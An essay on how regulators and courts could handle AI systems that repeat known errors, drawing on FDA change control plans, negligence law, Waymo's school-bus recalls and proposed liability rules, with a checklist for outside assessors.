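The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise significant changes to a medical device. A 2022 law allows manufacturers to ask it to approve some future changes in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for retraining and testing, and the effect on patients. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if each one passes the agreed tests.

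Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans misses some cases from one make of scanner. The plan could let the manufacturer retrain it on more scans of that make, provided the new version still detects at least 95% of bleeds on every other make. The new version could meet that limit and still miss a bleed that the old one caught. The FDA's approach is a process with fixed performance limits, much like a release gate. It would protect earlier corrections only if the plan also required the program to pass a stored test for each of them.

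### Why earlier knowledge matters in court

In American law, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) explains that this standard is difficult to apply to learned systems because developers can't predict everything such a system will do. The paper discusses a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the sensor system mistook a truck for a cloud. Perhaps the designers should have tested that case, but nobody could list every similar case.

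Smart and his co-authors propose that courts look at what developers control, including how thoroughly they test a system and how clearly they explain its limits. This approach works particularly well for known errors, because after the first failure the company has a recording of the case and doesn't have to imagine it. If it releases a new version without testing that case, or doesn't tell users that the problem remains, its fault is much easier to identify than the reason the network failed.

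Knowing about an error does not always oblige a company to eliminate it. American courts often compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars would pass 219 stopped school buses a year. If each pass had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a child, and the court valued that loss at $10 million, the expected loss would be 219 × 0.0001 × $10 million, or $219,000 a year. The company would be negligent if it refused a correction costing $100,000 a year, but by this formula alone it could refuse one costing $5 million.

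Courts generally admit evidence of earlier accidents to show that a company knew of a danger, provided that they are similar enough to the one on trial, so lawyers also argue about which failures count as the same error. A federal rule of evidence prevents an injured person from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault for that accident. This lets companies make repairs without appearing to admit fault. But if the error later injures someone else, the rule does not exclude the earlier repair, which can help show that the company knew of the danger.

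Software updates may extend this responsibility. Courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it left the factory, so a manufacturer can defend itself by showing it met the state of the art at that time. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that courts should evaluate each software update separately. The defence would then be much weaker for a fault the manufacturer discovered after selling the car but before releasing the update. Every new release would have to account for the errors known by then.

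Robertson writes about cars that share the driving with a person, but the argument applies at least as well to driverless ones. The argument's weakness is that a company could try to avoid new responsibility by not updating its cars. Courts have been reluctant to require updates after a sale, although Robertson cites work suggesting that this is changing as technology develops.

### The argument for a no-repeat standard

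The case for demanding more than existing law does rests on three factual premises and a moral one:

1. The company knew about the error.
2. It could correct every copy at once.
3. It could test the correction before release.
4. A company that could have prevented a repeat is responsible for it.

A company can know that its system makes an error before it knows why. In October 2025, for example, Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses but may have known only one of the reasons. A large company can also receive a complaint weeks before anyone who can understand it reads it. It is still fair to treat an error as known, even if its cause is unclear, once the company has a credible report and has had a reasonable time to read it.

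The second premise combines two tasks, developing a correction and sending it to every copy. Finished software can be sent quickly, and Waymo took 12 days to send its school bus correction. Developing a correction that works can take far longer. When Waymo recalled its cars in 2026 because they might drive into standing water on faster roads, it had no final remedy, so it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. Every affected car had these interim measures by 20 April (NHTSA). A company can therefore usually restrict every copy quickly, even if it can't yet correct any of them. The restrictions may lose it business, but it can't claim that it had no way to prevent a repeat.

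The third premise is strongest for the recorded failure and its close variants. If a new version fails on a stored test, the company has no good excuse for releasing it. For the rest of the error class, testing can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Waymo validated its school bus correction before release, and its cars still passed buses afterwards.

The company deserves blame if it skipped a test, ignored a report or kept cars in a situation it knew they handled badly. If an error recurs on an unusual street after thorough testing, it may be nobody's fault. The company can still be the right party to pay for it, because it chose to run the service and profits from it, while the person at the kerb did neither.

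### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to a no-repeat standard is that total harm matters more than repeats. Suppose version A of a car's software injures 10 people a year, two of them through a known error, while version B injures 30 but repeats no known error. A regulator that banned every repeat would force the company to use B. A no-repeat standard should never force a company to install a more dangerous version.

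But the regulator can allow version A, make the company pay for the two repeats, and restrict the cars in the situation where the repeats happen. A few repeats soon after a remedy also quickly show that the company's corrections are unreliable, which the total does not show. By comparison, a fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its death rate is low.

A strict rule may also discourage reporting. Suppose a regulator charges $100,000 for each repeat of a recorded error. A company that records an error and reduces it from 200 failures a year to ten pays $1 million a year. A rival with 200 failures that never records the error pays nothing. The charge must therefore apply once anyone has credibly reported the error, and hiding an error must carry a higher penalty than repeating it. American aviation takes a gentler approach, in which pilots who promptly report their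 own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

A strict rule could also keep safer products off the market. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi predicted that makers of driverless cars might face more liability even as the total number of accidents fell. They expected juries to be harsh on unfamiliar technology, particularly if a company had exaggerated its safety, kept secrets or weighed the cost of a precaution against people's lives. This was only a forecast, but it fits a company that promises "never again" and then repeats the error. This objection to a strict rule is a good reason to limit punitive damages for companies that recorded their errors and tested honestly, but a weaker reason to leave injured people without compensation.

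Human drivers are not required never to repeat an error either. A driver who passes a school bus can pay a fine and drive on, although the law treats repeat offenders more severely. In Texas, a court can suspend a driver's licence for up to six months after a second conviction for passing a school bus. Applying that rule to a whole fleet as if it were one driver would be too harsh, because a fleet drives so much more. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, roughly what an average American drives in 150 years. The fair comparison is the number of failures per stopped bus, which favours limiting the rate of repeats over banning them.

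### Three workable versions

A regulator could turn the standard into an enforceable rule in several ways:

| Version | What the company must do | Who must prove what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for repeats | Pay for any harm from a repeat, however careful it was | The injured person proves that the failure fits the error class and came after the remedy date | Most repeats injure nobody, so they cost nothing unless the rule adds a fixed charge |
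| Duty to show evidence | Keep the copies out of the situation until it has shown stated evidence that the correction works | The company proves that it has met the conditions | Good evidence does not prevent every repeat |
| Limit on the recurrence rate | Withdraw the copies from the situation if repeats exceed a set rate per exposure | The company supplies the counts and an outsider checks them | It permits some repeats |

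Smart and colleagues quote the law professor David Vladeck's four reasons for strict liability. The injured person did nothing wrong, the makers can absorb the cost or spread it through prices, everyone avoids expensive litigation about fault, and a predictable rule may encourage innovation. Strict liability saves especially large litigation costs for known errors because nobody has to explain why the network failed. But it also gives the company a strong motive to define the error class narrowly, so a regulator should approve the definition.

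Suppose a fleet passed 20 stopped buses in 400,000 encounters before a remedy and six in 1.2 million afterwards. The rate fell by 90%, from 5 per 100,000 encounters to 0.5. Under strict liability, the company would pay for any harm from the six repeats. Under a limit of 1 per 100,000, it could continue operating, because the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.99 per 100,000. A seventh failure would have raised that bound to 1.1, above the limit. Under a duty to show evidence, the company would have had to justify the remedy before the 1.2 million encounters began, and the six failures would be a reason to re-examine that evidence.

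A rate limit allows more repeats as a fleet grows. If each car met two stopped buses a day, a limit of 1 repeat per 100,000 encounters would allow about 22 repeats a year for 3,000 cars and 146 for 20,000, the fleet size Waymo plans, according to Claims Journal. The regulator should therefore also cap the yearly total or lower the permitted rate as the fleet expands.

For an error that could kill somebody, the duty to show evidence should come first, because it is the only one of the three that applies before anyone is exposed to the corrected system. Strict liability can then cover harm the evidence did not predict. A rate limit alone suits frequent but less serious errors, such as wrong hotel dates.

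### What an outside assessor should ask to see

NHTSA's letters to Tesla and Waymo are good models for an assessor. The agency asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which software version was running at each incident, and whether the company had withdrawn the old version (NHTSA). A fuller list would cover the whole life of a correction:

| Ask for | What to check |
|---|---|
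| The definition of the error class, with every revision | Whether the company narrowed it after a later failure |
| The original recording and the saved test | Whether the old version still fails on it |
| The suspected cause | Who confirmed it, and which known failures it does not explain |
| The full test suite and its oracles | Whether the tests cover the whole class, and which cases the company used in training |
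| Results for the exact version released | Whether anyone excluded a failed run, and how the model performs with its guards off |
| Everything else that changed in the same release | Whether another change could explain the improvement |
| The installation date for every copy | Whether any copy missed the remedy, and whether a user can switch it off |
| Weekly failures and exposures, before and after the remedy | Whether the rate fell, and whether the company counted both periods in the same way |
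| The ways in which the company finds failures | Whether it checks a random sample or waits for complaints |
| Test results for every later version | Whether an update weakened or removed the correction |
| The plan for a recurrence | Who can restrict the service, and how quickly |

The entry on other changes matters in the school bus case because Waymo's November 2025 release combined the correction with other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses. If the cars then passed buses less often, that would not show which change had helped.

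The assessor should also write some new test cases and watch the company run them on the released version, in case the company has trained the system on its stored cases.
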